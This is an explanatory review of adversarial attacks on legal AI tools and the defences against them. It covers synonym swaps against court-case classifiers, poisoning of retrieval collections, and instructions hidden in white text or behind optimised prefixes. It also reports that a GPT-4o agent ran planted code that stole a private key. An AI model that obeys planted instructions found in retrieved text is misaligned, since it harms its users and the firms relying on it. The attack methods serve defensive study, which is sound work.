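Raj and Devi attacked models that classify whole court cases. Their method needs only the model's scores, not its gradients. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls, to find the words that matter most. It replaces those words with close synonyms and checks whether the label changes. It discards the result if a separate model rates the new text as too different from the original. The average European Court of Human Rights case in their data has 1,619 words, so ranking the words would take about 1,600 queries before the first swap.

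The models performed a different task on each of three sets of cases. For the European Court, they predicted whether the court had found any violation, and for India's Supreme Court, whether at least one petition had succeeded. For the US Supreme Court, they identified the area of law, such as civil rights or criminal procedure, rather than predicting a judgment.

H-BERT was the strongest model overall. It splits a case into overlapping chunks, processes each one and combines the results. The other models processed only the last 512 tokens of each case. The table shows H-BERT's accuracy before and after adversarial training, in which developers add attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data.

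| Cases | Ordinary training, clean text | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, clean text | Adversarial training, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Court of Human Rights | 81.03% | 39.18% | 83.67% | 69.32% |
| US Supreme Court | 78.02% | 43.19% | 78.09% | 61.53% |
| Supreme Court of India | 74.89% | 37.21% | 71.53% | 58.29% |

The European and Indian tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Under attack, the ordinary model did worse than that, which shows that the swaps steered it to the wrong answer and didn't only obscure the text.

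Raj and Devi trained the hardened model on a combined loss, which in simplified form is:

*L* = *L*(original text, correct label) + γ × *L*(attacked text, correct label)

The number γ sets how much weight the attacked texts get. Training started with three passes through the original data. In each of the next seven passes, the method generated new attacked texts from a fraction of the cases and added them. On the European cases, the attack lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by about 42 percentage points and the hardened model's by about 14. With hardening, accuracy on clean text rose slightly for the European cases but fell by about three points for the Indian cases.

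Raj and Devi also tried a less demanding alternative, in which they translated cases into French and back and added the results to the training data. H-BERT's accuracy under attack on the European cases rose only to 46.10%, so adding general variety to the training text was evidently less effective than adding examples of the attack.

### Do the swaps keep the meaning?

These figures depend on the correct answer staying the same after the swaps, which is doubtful for some of them. Raj and Devi set a lenient similarity threshold of 0.5, where 1 means identical. In one of their published examples, "failed to tell" becomes "faulted to tell", which is ungrammatical. In another, one statement by an appellant becomes several. The Indian text was already damaged before the attack, with "could not" appearing as "companyld number", so the model had learned from partly garbled cases.

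A small change in wording can greatly change a text's legal meaning. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes replacing "Congress" with "Senate" in a news story as subtle. In a legal document, the same swap would refer to a different body with different powers. If a swap changes a material fact, the classifier's new prediction may be correct, and counting it as an error would overstate the attack's success.

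Stricter rules on word swaps can prevent most of these attacks from succeeding. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried HotFlip on whole words, they required the new word to have a very similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. With one or two swaps, they fooled the classifier on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had got right. Raj and Devi allowed more swaps under looser rules, so their much higher success reflects the rules as well as the models.

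A real litigant works under different limits from the attacks in these experiments. The datasets use the court's account of the facts in decided cases, whereas a litigant writes a brief and can choose any wording that the evidence supports and the other side can't call false. Some synonym swaps would fail that test, but a litigant can also reorder the facts, leave some out or rewrite whole paragraphs. The experiments may therefore exaggerate or understate what a litigant could do.

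### How far to trust adversarial training

Raj and Devi tested the hardened model on "1000 adversarial examples, as earlier". This could mean that they ran the attack again on the hardened model, or that they reused texts that had fooled the original model. If they reused texts, the 69.32% accuracy would show only that some of those texts no longer worked. The paper doesn't make clear which test they ran, so the figure is best treated as an upper estimate of the model's accuracy against an attacker who adapts.

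Ebrahimi and colleagues did attack their hardened model directly. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. (Raj and Devi's accuracy happens to be the same number, but here a high figure is bad for the defender.) The hardened model also made slightly fewer errors on clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to training against a weaker attack than the one used in the test. To save time, they made all the character changes at once after a single backward pass in training, whereas the test attack used a full beam search. Training on random character changes hardly helped, leaving the success rate at 95.63%.

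The only result covered here for adversarial training against universal triggers comes from film reviews. Arockiaraj and colleagues generated new triggers after each round of training and added them to the training data for the next round. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, still far below the 89% the classifier had scored on clean text. Xu and colleagues tested no defence, so there is no comparable result for unfair-clause detection.

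Training a model to resist one attack may still leave it open to others. Tamber and colleagues trained text-scoring models, such as those that rank search results, on several kinds of attack and found that protection against one often didn't carry over to the rest. A legal classifier trained only on synonym swaps might therefore still misclassify text containing an inserted trigger. Training on a combination of attacks worked better, sometimes better than training only on the attack used in the test, and it could also improve performance on ordinary text.

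Tamber and colleagues also found that a weak attack can make a model look much safer than it is. They allowed their own attacks up to 512 steps, with 256 candidate texts at each step. The attacker's access to the model also matters. *WADBERT* (2026) reports tests of a detector of malicious web traffic, built on a BERT-type model, against five attacks. The gradient-based attack had a higher success rate on both datasets than the four that used only queries. Raj and Devi's attack also uses only queries, so an attacker with the weights of a legal predictor might do more damage than they report.

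### Removing irrelevant words

Another way to defend a classifier is to stop it from learning shortcuts. *Knowledge is Power* reports that LEGAL-BERT often based its predictions on punctuation and function words. In one example, changing the word "the" altered which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the model predicted a state had violated. Such a change is legally irrelevant, and an attacker could exploit the model's sensitivity to it without changing the facts of the case.

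The paper proposes two remedies, both of which begin with software that extracts simple statements of who did what to whom. The first removes much of the remaining text before training. The second keeps that text but limits how far the model can connect it with the extracted words. On clean text, the second raised an F1 score on one European Court task from 70.0% to 73.8%.

The evidence on robustness is much weaker than the paper claims. The text reports that LEGAL-BERT changed at least 14.40% of its judgments under attack, but in the results table, none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 0.47% of its predictions on the two European Court tasks. The text also reports an improvement of at least 14% from both remedies on one of these tasks, which is impossible if the model was already more than 99% stable.

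The table shows more room for improvement on a task that sorts contract clauses by topic. Changes to general words altered 11.27% of LEGAL-BERT's labels there, and the remedies reduced this to 9.09% and 10.35%. But the method that removes text made the model less stable against changes to auxiliary verbs, such as "have" or "must", which altered 7.36% of labels, up from 1.52%.

*Knowledge is Power* also reports a more impressive result: the share of contract clauses whose label changed fell from 58.10% to 17.44%. The researchers measured this on a subset of clauses they had picked because LEGAL-BERT was vulnerable on them. Almost any different model would look better on such a subset, since its weak points would lie elsewhere. A fair test would search for weak points in the new model as well. None of these tests involved a determined attacker, so they are weak evidence that the method works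 as a security measure.

### What is known about current models

No one is known to have repeated Xu and colleagues' attack, or Raj and Devi's, on a current large language model. The closest legal test is *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, from 2025, which gave two of Google's Gemini models altered law exam questions in English and German. One alteration inserted random characters. The other replaced about 15% of the tokens with words that a language model rated as plausible in context.

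The random characters had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newer of the two. Its accuracy on English multiple-choice questions stayed at 74%, and its score on open English questions, originally 4.14 out of 5, fell by only 0.12 points. The German scores fell further, by four percentage points on multiple choice and 0.43 points on open questions. Replacing words lowered scores more, especially on open questions.

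Random changes are a weak test because a model that handles typing errors may still fail on a rare string that a search would find. Word replacement can be too harsh a test, because a word that fits the context need not mean the same thing, and replacing 15% of the words in an exam question can change its correct answer. The study also had Gemini classify terms-of-service clauses, but only unaltered ones. Testing altered clauses would have allowed a comparison with Xu and colleagues.

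The older kind of classifier is also still relevant. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a LEGAL-BERT classifier with Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, on the CLAUDETTE clauses. LEGAL-BERT reached an average F1 score of 0.85 across the two labels. Llama scored 0.53 with a simple prompt and at most 0.74 after an automated search for better prompts. Larger and newer models may well do better, but a consumer group with little money still had good reason in 2025 to choose the type of model that Xu and colleagues successfully attacked. Lee and colleagues cite that attack but did not test whether either of their models resists it.

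Evidence from outside law is mixed on whether attacks transfer between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested strings meant to make language models comply with harmful requests. Across 13 open models, a string that worked on one often failed on another. Some models resisted even strings built for them, and this seemed to depend on how developers had trained them to refuse. Getting a model to break a refusal is a different task from getting it to mislabel a clause, so these results don't show that a legal classifier would resist. They do suggest that attackers who can't identify the model behind a product will have less success with strings built on another model than the 2019 experiments implied.

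*FlipJev* (2026) reports a fast black-box method for finding universal adversarial suffixes that work on what it calls typed decision models. These suffixes are strings added to the end of an input. Universal triggers are therefore not limited to the models of 2019 or 2022, and attackers do not always need gradients to find them.

A direct test on legal text would be fairly simple. A researcher could prompt a current open-weight model to label the CLAUDETTE clauses, search for triggers while keeping the prompt fixed, and try them on contracts not used in the search. The researcher could also compare the triggers with a plain sentence telling the model to answer "fair". A language model might follow that instruction, which LEGAL-BERT could not do, and an attacker would then have little need for gradients.

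## How does a planted document get retrieved?

A company that inserts a trigger into its own terms of service knows that the clause checker will process it, but someone who plants a document in a large collection cannot be sure that the model will see it. A research tool may search millions of passages and give its language model only five, and a planted instruction or invented precedent has no effect unless it is among them. Many experiments on prompt injection skip the search step by putting the planted text directly into the model's input. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) included this step and found that searches for ordinary questions never returned a plain planted instruction, but that an attacker can get the instruction retrieved for less than a dollar per question.

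### How dense retrieval ranks passages

Dense retrieval is search by embeddings, which match meaning instead of shared words. An embedding model, also called a retriever, computes the embeddings, and the software scores each passage by how close it lies to the question. The usual score is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

Here *q* and *p* are the embeddings of the question and the passage, and ‖*q*‖ is the length of *q* when pictured as an arrow. The score is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The software ranks the passages by score and passes the top *K* to the language model. Some retrievers use only the dot product *q* · *p*, which favours longer arrows as well as closer alignment.

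To be retrieved, a planted passage only has to score higher than the *K*th-best genuine one. Chang and colleagues set *K* at five and measured how similar the fifth-best genuine passage was to the question. In a medical collection where their attack never failed, the average similarity was about 0.64. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and as high as 0.82 where it failed. By the same logic, a settled point of law that hundreds of judgments restate in similar words should be harder to attack than an obscure one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

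### Poisoning a collection with gradients

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a searched collection so that they are retrieved and influence the answer. The gradient-based version uses the same token swaps as the attacks on classifiers, with a different goal. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, define it as a search for the passage *a* with the highest average similarity to a set of target questions:

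maximise over *a*: average over *q* of sim(*q*, *a*)

The attacker gathers questions like those that users will ask, groups similar ones and builds one passage for each group. Each passage starts as arbitrary text. At each step, the attacker picks a position, uses the gradient to list promising replacement tokens, computes how similar each would make the passage to the group's questions, and keeps the best one if it raises the similarity. Computing the true similarity is necessary because the gradient is a rough guide. Su and colleagues found that the gradient's top-ranked replacement was the best available only 9% of the time, and one of the ten best 58% of the time.

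Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran an attack of this kind from 2023 and largely confirmed the original results. The original code took about four hours on one graphics processor to produce a single 50-token passage. They cut this to 15 minutes by optimising the passage to match the average of the questions' embeddings. When the score is a dot product, the average similarity to many questions equals the similarity to their average, so one calculation can replace many. Producing 50 passages now takes about 12.5 processor-hours instead of 200.

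A follow-up study, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026), tested the faster attack on newer retrievers, most of them built from large language models. The table combines results from both studies. In each case the researchers planted 50 passages among about 2.7 million from Wikipedia. Success means at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results for a question the attacker had not used to create the passages.

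| Retriever | Year of test | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 2025 | 99.4% |
| ANCE | 2025 | 43.4% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 2025 | 31.5% |
| DPR, trained on this dataset only | 2025 | 12.0% |
| BGE-M3 | 2026 | 21.2% |
| Linq | 2026 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 | 2026 | 5.2% |
| GTE | 2026 | 0.0% |

Both studies conclude that newer retrievers resist better. The trend is uneven, since DPR, from 2020, resisted better than the slightly newer Contriever and ANCE. Results also vary with the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the attack's success rate against Linq rose to 43.8%.

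Contriever is an outlier partly because it scores by dot product and an attacker can inflate the length of its embeddings. In one of the 2025 tests, the embeddings of planted passages had an average length of 8.51, against 1.69 for genuine passages. With Dragon+, a more robust retriever that also uses the dot product, the figures were 70.87 and 65.65. Results from Contriever alone are therefore weak evidence about other products.

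The attacker also needs the weights of the retriever being targeted. In the 2025 study, passages built against one retriever mostly had a 0.0% success rate against another. Knowing the users' questions mattered less for the weakest models. When the researchers targeted the collection's own passages instead of users' questions, planted passages equal to 0.01% of the collection reached the top 20 for over 80% of questions on Contriever. In the smaller of the two collections, that was about one passage among 8,674. The same method had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

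### Why low success rates can mislead

A success rate of 5% or even zero in these tests doesn't show that a retriever is safe, partly because HotFlip is a fairly weak search. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, built a stronger gradient-based attack and tried it on nine retrievers. The planted passage consistently came first when the attacker knew the exact question. When the attacker knew only the topic, planting at most one passage per million put the attacker's text among the top results for most questions on that topic. Only attacks on arbitrary questions remained difficult.

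The 50-passage tests measure that difficult case, in which an attacker tries to make planted text appear in answers on any topic. A litigant's aim is narrower and much closer to the topic attack. Someone disputing a liability cap, for example, wants the planted text to appear when the other side's lawyer asks about liability caps.

White-box access to a retriever is also more realistic than white-box access to a leading language model. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time had public weights, and that some commercial search software uses retrievers with public weights.

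Planted passages are probably also retrieved less often from larger collections. Su and colleagues searched only 10,000 randomly chosen passages, and a single passage planted using their method reached ANCE's top 20 for 81% of questions, about 15 percentage points more than with HotFlip. In the 2025 reproduction, one HotFlip passage among 2.7 million succeeded against ANCE for only 1% to 2% of questions from the same dataset. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but collection size is the most likely cause of such a large gap, because a larger collection contains more passages that match a question well. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites another reproduction in which success fell as a collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand.

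Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between collection size and attack success across 11 collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. The collections also differ in subject and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Their attack also makes one passage match one question very closely, so few genuine passages can outrank it even in a large collection.

### A legal test that needs no gradients

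The most direct legal evidence comes from Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. Their method is much simpler than a gradient search. They copied the question, appended the text they wanted retrieved, and added the result to the collection.

The questions came from Australian Open Legal QA, a public dataset. One asks how a 2015 case clarified the "reasonable grounds" needed for a search without a warrant. The researchers joined five kinds of text to these questions, including some unrelated to law, and counted a success when the planted document ranked in the top two results.

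| Text joined to the question | Contriever | SPECTER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented personal details | 82% | 78% |
| Passage for a HotpotQA question | 88% | 81% |
| Passage for a Natural Questions question | 84% | 89% |
| Synthetic legal text, first type | 88% | 90% |
| Synthetic legal text, second type | 81% | 92% |

SPECTER, a retriever trained on scientific papers, did no better than Contriever, so Contriever's own weakness can't be the whole explanation. Neither model is new or made for law. The test covered only retrieval, not whether a language model would have repeated the planted text.

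The attacker in this test knows the question word for word, which a real one rarely would. To check how much this matters, Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions. They did this only for medical questions. They describe the decrease in the attack's success as slight, but on one set of exam questions the average success rate fell from about 83% to 69%. On the other two sets it stayed at 80% or higher in every test. An opponent can often predict what a lawyer will ask, but the lawyer's phrasing could still differ a good deal from the guess.

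### Why a copied question works

A document about someone's email address can rank near the top for a question about police searches. Xian and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which the added text moves the question's embedding. When the question and the added text have nearly perpendicular embeddings, joining them shifts the question's embedding by a vector *v* that is nearly perpendicular to the original embedding. In their measurements, the angle between the question's embedding and *v* averaged 92° to 99°.

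Suppose the question's embedding has length 1. After the shift, the document's embedding still extends 1 unit in the question's direction, and by Pythagoras its total length is √(1 + ‖*v*‖²). Its cosine similarity to the question is therefore:

cos = 1 / √(1 + ‖*v*‖²)

A perpendicular shift half as long as the question's embedding gives a cosine similarity of 1 / √1.25, or about 0.89. A shift as long as the embedding gives 0.71, and one twice as long gives 0.45. If the retriever uses the dot product instead, a perpendicular shift doesn't lower the score, because the score depends only on the part of the document's embedding that points in the question's direction.

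Genuine passages often score lower than the planted document, because the planted document contains the question itself and a good answer is usually worded quite differently. With Contriever and a collection of medical textbooks, the five best genuine passages were on average about 70° from the question, a cosine of 0.34. The added text would have to shift the planted document's embedding by about 2.7 to bring its score that low.

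The margin depends on the retriever. With MedCPT, which was trained on medical searches, genuine passages lay only 41° to 53° away, and a shift of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 would cancel the advantage. Xian and colleagues took these measurements on medical text, so the margin in a legal collection is unknown. A retriever trained on legal searches might narrow it in the same way.

### Searching with embeddings alone

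Chang and colleagues wanted a method that works for any planted text without the retriever's weights. Their attacker can only send text to the embedding model and get the embedding back, as any paying customer can. That is enough to compute the similarity between a draft passage and the target question.

The attack puts a short prefix, ten tokens by default, in front of the planted text. A program first draws thousands of random prefixes, with every token equally likely at each position. It scores each prefix together with the planted text, then makes the tokens in the best-scoring prefixes more likely in the next draw. After 30 rounds, the draws have concentrated on prefixes that bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's. This is the cross-entropy method, which dates from the 1990s. The attack makes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model per question, which cost $0.21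 with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's cheaper models and up to $0.76 with Alibaba's.

The test used 100 questions on each of 11 standard search benchmarks, with one planted passage per question. On eight benchmarks, the passage reached the top five more than 97% of the time. The exceptions were a COVID-19 collection (87.6%), a collection of arguments and counterarguments called ArguAna (77.5%) and MS MARCO (74.0%), which brought the average down to 94.1%. Shorter prefixes succeeded less often, averaging 63.0% with five tokens and 28.4% with three.

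Newer and larger retrievers gave no protection. On a set of financial questions, the attack worked almost every time against all eight embedding models, including three sizes of Qwen3. The broad gradient attack had succeeded only 5.2% of the time against a Qwen3 retriever, but resisting that attack does not show that the retriever can resist one aimed at a single question. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) also reports a successful attack on a proprietary OpenAI embedding model without access to its weights.

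The attacker still has to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. A prefix built on the smallest Qwen3 model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, but prefixes built on OpenAI's model worked an average of 74% of the time across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test the attack on systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank the results.

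### Reconciling the two results

Plain injections were never retrieved, while documents containing a copied question were retrieved 78% to 92% of the time. These findings are compatible because the planted texts were different. The plain injection was a general command to the model that didn't mention the question's subject, whereas Xian and colleagues put the whole question into every planted document.

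Chang and colleagues tested copied questions too, with mixed results. On ArguAna, copying worked only about 20% of the time. Its questions are entire arguments averaging 193 words, and the comparison appears to have limited both methods to the same short prefix, so the copy probably contained only a fragment of each question. When an AI agent rewrote the user's question before searching, copying worked 56% of the time on one task and 100% on others. When the rest of the planted passage was about the right subject and the retriever was Contriever, copying worked 97% to 100% of the time.

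On the same three datasets, a single passage of on-topic misinformation with no added prefix reached the top five results for 46%, 56% and 100% of questions. This matters for law because much of what an attacker might plant is already on topic. An invented case summary resembles the questions it is meant to answer, as would the hidden legal argument in the first Brazilian Supreme Court case. A bare instruction to an AI does not resemble a lawyer's question, so it needs a copied question or an optimised prefix to be retrieved.

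### What happens after retrieval

A language model may not act on a planted passage even when a search retrieves it. In the experiment closest to a legal disclosure set, Chang and colleagues used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and planted one email for each of ten questions about a user's work. Searches returned the optimised emails almost every time, but an agent running GPT-4o gave the attacker's fixed answer in only 2% of trials, or 16% when the email also contained a copy of the question. When several agents shared the work, the same model ran planted code that stole a private key in up to 80% of trials. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the variation between tasks matters more than the exact figures.

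Opposing litigants might also try to poison the same collection. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had several attackers push different wrong answers to the same question. An attack based on copying the question made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 74% of the time without rivals and 8% of the time with them. The success rate of Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger, gradient-based attack fell only from 87% to 58%. Competition therefore favours the side with more technical skill, but the user may get a wrong answer whichever attacker wins.

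### Which legal collections can outsiders write to?

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can add a document to the collection. Xian and colleagues defend this assumption for medicine by pointing out that PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, is publicly accessible. But public access only lets people read PubMed, and adding an abstract normally requires publishing a paper. Similarly, the public can read many legal collections but can't add to them.

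| Collection | Can an interested outsider add text? | Main obstacle for the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open web | Yes, anyone can publish a page | Competition from other pages, and the search engine's own ranking |
| Court docket | Yes, if they are a party or the court lets them file | The filing is signed, and the opponent will read it |
| Disclosure set | Yes, the side that hands over the documents | Altering or inventing evidence is serious misconduct |
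| Uploaded files and inboxes | Yes, anyone whose documents the firm saves | Guessing which questions the firm will ask |
| Closed database of statutes and judgments | Not directly | The publisher takes its text from courts and legislatures |

The open web is the easiest place to plant a document and the worst source of law. A tool that searches the web when its own database has no answer is most exposed on obscure points, where a planted document is also likely to face the weakest competition from genuine ones. It is harder to plant a document in a docket or disclosure set without being caught. However, one side may supply most of the documents in a disclosure set, so planted text could make up a far larger share than the tiny fractions in the experiments.

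A firm's own files may be the most neglected risk. Lawyers routinely save drafts, letters and attachments from the other side, and a tool that searches the whole folder may treat them like the firm's own work. A planted document can also stay in the folder after the matter closes and turn up in someone else's search.

Closed databases of statutes and judgments are the safest from planted documents. The Australian legal test shows that documents added to a legal collection can mislead retrievers, but it does not show that outsiders can add documents to an official one. Litigants' text can still enter legal databases in two ways. Some commercial services also hold briefs and other filings, which parties write. Judges also quote the parties' arguments, so a litigant's wording can enter a database through a genuine judgment, but only if a judge chooses to repeat it.

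### When there is nothing to retrieve

Retrieval is often not an obstacle for the attacker when a tool reviews a single contract. If the tool gives the whole document to the language model, the counterparty's text is certain to reach the model, so the attacker needs neither a copied question nor an optimised prefix. A plain-language instruction is most practical in this situation.

Some tools split long contracts into passages and search them for each question. Even then, the planted text competes with perhaps 50 other passages instead of millions, and with *K* set at five, a passage picked at random would be retrieved about one time in ten. The counterparty also wrote the competing passages. An instruction inside the limitation clause will reach the model whenever the search returns that clause, and the search must return it for the tool to answer a question about liability.

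## Which defences stop planted text in a retrieval pipeline?

A planted document passes through several stages before it can affect an answer, and developers can check it at each one. Suppose a law firm's research tool searches a folder of saved correspondence, and an opponent emails the firm a PDF. The PDF contains an instruction in white text and a visible passage that misstates how courts read liability caps. Simple checks at the first stage work well against the white text. The misleading passage is harder to stop at any stage because it looks like what the lawyer was searching for.

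### Cleaning the file

Sanitisation deletes text that a human reader would not see, such as white type or words placed outside the page. Unicode normalisation replaces unusual versions of characters with standard ones, and developers who use it usually also delete invisible characters.

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested both methods on 6,200 pages written in the style of social media. They planted instructions in hidden text, off-screen text, image descriptions, labels for screen readers and invisible characters. Their prompt told the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text, but it still followed them for 24.9% of questions on average.

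Sanitisation cut the success rate of hidden text from 34.0% to 12.3%, and normalisation cut that of invisible characters from 23.2% to 7.8%, but each hardly affected the other kind of attack. Guo and Wei also required every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage, and regenerated any sentence that didn't. Together, the three measures cut the average success rate to 4.7%.

They repeated the test on 2,350 real blogs, product documents and forum pages, with both static and adaptive attacks.

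| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalisation | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitisation | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All three measures | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The adaptive attack raised success by about a quarter, both with all three measures and with the prompt alone. An attack tailored to the defences should have gained more against the defended system, so its instructions were probably stronger in general. The 5.4% is not a worst case, because Guo and Wei leave attackers who know the system's prompt to future work.

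Both defences had small drawbacks. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalisation added five. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

Almost half of the attacks that still succeeded put their instructions in the page's visible body text, which a sanitiser is designed to keep. An instruction written as a visible contract clause would get through in the same way.

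Normalisation can also damage legal text. A common standard, NFKC, turns superscript digits into ordinary ones. If a contract stores its footnote marks as superscript characters, "30¹ days" becomes "301 days". It is safer to normalise only the copy that the software scans for attacks, or to leave superscripts unchanged.

Lawyers handle more PDFs than web pages, and there are many ways to hide text in a PDF. A more general check is to turn each page into an image, read it with optical character recognition, and flag any words that appear only in the text extracted from the file. This should catch white, tiny and off-page text, including the white text in the Brazilian and Connecticut filings. Guo and Wei included about 200 PDF and SVG pages but did not try this comparison, so its false positive rate on legal files is unknown. Faint scans would probably cause some false alarms. Flagging a mismatch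 is better than silently deleting the text, because hidden text may be evidence of misconduct.

### Spotting unusual documents in the index

Once the white text is gone, the software computes embeddings for what remains. Xian and colleagues, who got planted documents retrieved by copying the user's question into them, also built a detector for such documents. It needs a set of trusted documents related to the questions that the defender wants to protect. It then scores each new document by how unusual its embedding is:

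*s*(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the new document's embedding, μ is the average of the trusted embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The score is a squared Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the trusted embeddings typically vary by 2 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A document 1 unit from the average scores 0.25 if it differs in the first direction and 100 if it differs in the second, although its ordinary distance from the average is the same in both cases.

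The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the trusted ones. On medical collections it caught nearly all the planted documents, but the attackers in these tests did not adapt to it. At that threshold, it will also flag about 5% of ordinary documents, or 50,000 in a collection of a million. The false alarm rate may be higher for a law firm's files, because legitimate documents can also be unusual, such as the first letter about a new area of law. An invented case summary in the style of a real judgment might not look unusual, so the detector could miss it.

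A much simpler check also catches copied questions. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (*CamoDocs*, 2026) removed any retrieved passage that contained a close match to the user's question. Existing attacks then succeeded less than 12% of the time. A version that used a small language model also caught paraphrased questions. Their own attack, which does not copy the question, still succeeded 26% to 78% of the time against the simple check, depending on the model and dataset.

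### Weakening planted strings

Gradient-based attacks on retrievers usually depend on a short string that moves a document's embedding closer to the question's. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to weaken the string's effect.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, computes an embedding for each one, and averages the embeddings in different combinations. It runs a search with each set of averages and keeps the documents that appear most often. A fragment of a normal document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole, whereas a planted string affects only the fragments that contain it. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. If two fragments contain planted strings, three combinations include both. The other seven are good under the assumption in the paper's analysis that one bad fragment in a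 combination does no harm.

RAGMask takes the highest-ranked documents, hides a few tokens at a time, and recomputes each document's similarity to the question. If hiding some tokens makes the similarity drop sharply, RAGMask deletes those tokens and ranks the documents again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on two collections with four retrievers and four kinds of attack. Both methods made planted documents less likely to be retrieved. RAGPart blocked slightly more of them, while RAGMask kept more of the useful results. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to adapt to RAGPart because doing so would require an embedding of unusual length, but they did not test an attack designed to defeat it. Chang and colleagues found that a cruder method, masking tokens at random, barely affected their optimised prefixes.

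Neither method can stop a fluent falsehood on the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Berlin is the capital of France, which closely matches a question about France's capital. The opponent's passage on liability caps would get past both methods for the same reason. RAGMask might also damage genuine clauses. Hiding "limitation of liability" in a real liability clause would lower the clause's similarity to a question about liability, so the software could delete the words that make the clause relevant.

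### Finding groups of planted passages

Attackers often plant several passages that support the same false answer, and those passages tend to resemble one another. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked at 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. In 862 of them, a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved planted passages into a single group.

GuardRAG uses this pattern to remove them. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then scores each group of three or more:

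suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

The defence deletes the group of passages with the highest score and gives the rest to the language model. In a test on Llama-2-13B, an old open model, with five planted passages per question, this cut attack success from 77% to 6%.

Jiao and colleagues then attacked their own defence. Splitting the five passages into two different groups left the attack's success rate at 6%. A white-box attacker who used feedback from GuardRAG to choose less similar passages succeeded 23% of the time, and the system answered only 64% of questions correctly.

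Jung and colleagues had published CamoDocs two months earlier. The attack mixes false statements with harmless text on the same subject, then uses gradients to change words in the harmless part so that the passages' embeddings spread apart. Its main target was TrustRAG, an older defence that removes tight clusters and passages that conflict with what the model learned in training. On HotpotQA, this raised the false passages' success rate against TrustRAG from 8.7% to 29.1%. On two other datasets, CamoDocs beat an older attack by only about three percentage points with the same model. Jiao and colleagues did not test GuardRAG against CamoDocs, but their white-box result suggests that spreading passages apart works against GuardRAG too.

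TrustRAG also removes much legitimate text when the model has no knowledge of its own to compare it with. Jung and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events. With no attack, TrustRAG deleted 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A law firm's private files are like NeoQA in that the model has never seen them.

GuardRAG can delete correct passages. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to the search results, it deleted many of them, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72% without any attack. This could be a problem in law, because judgments that apply a settled legal test often restate it in similar words and can form the large, compact and relevant groups that GuardRAG deletes. Removing near-duplicates is also risky, because an original clause and its amended version may differ by one number, and the software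 keeps whichever ranks higher.

Clustering also does little against an attacker who plants only one passage, as Chang and colleagues did. GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three passages, and the opponent's PDF may well contribute only one passage to the results.

### Filtering garbled text

Gradient searches often produce gibberish, which a language model can detect by measuring perplexity. Perplexity shows how poorly the model predicts a text:

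perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. The filter removes passages whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold.

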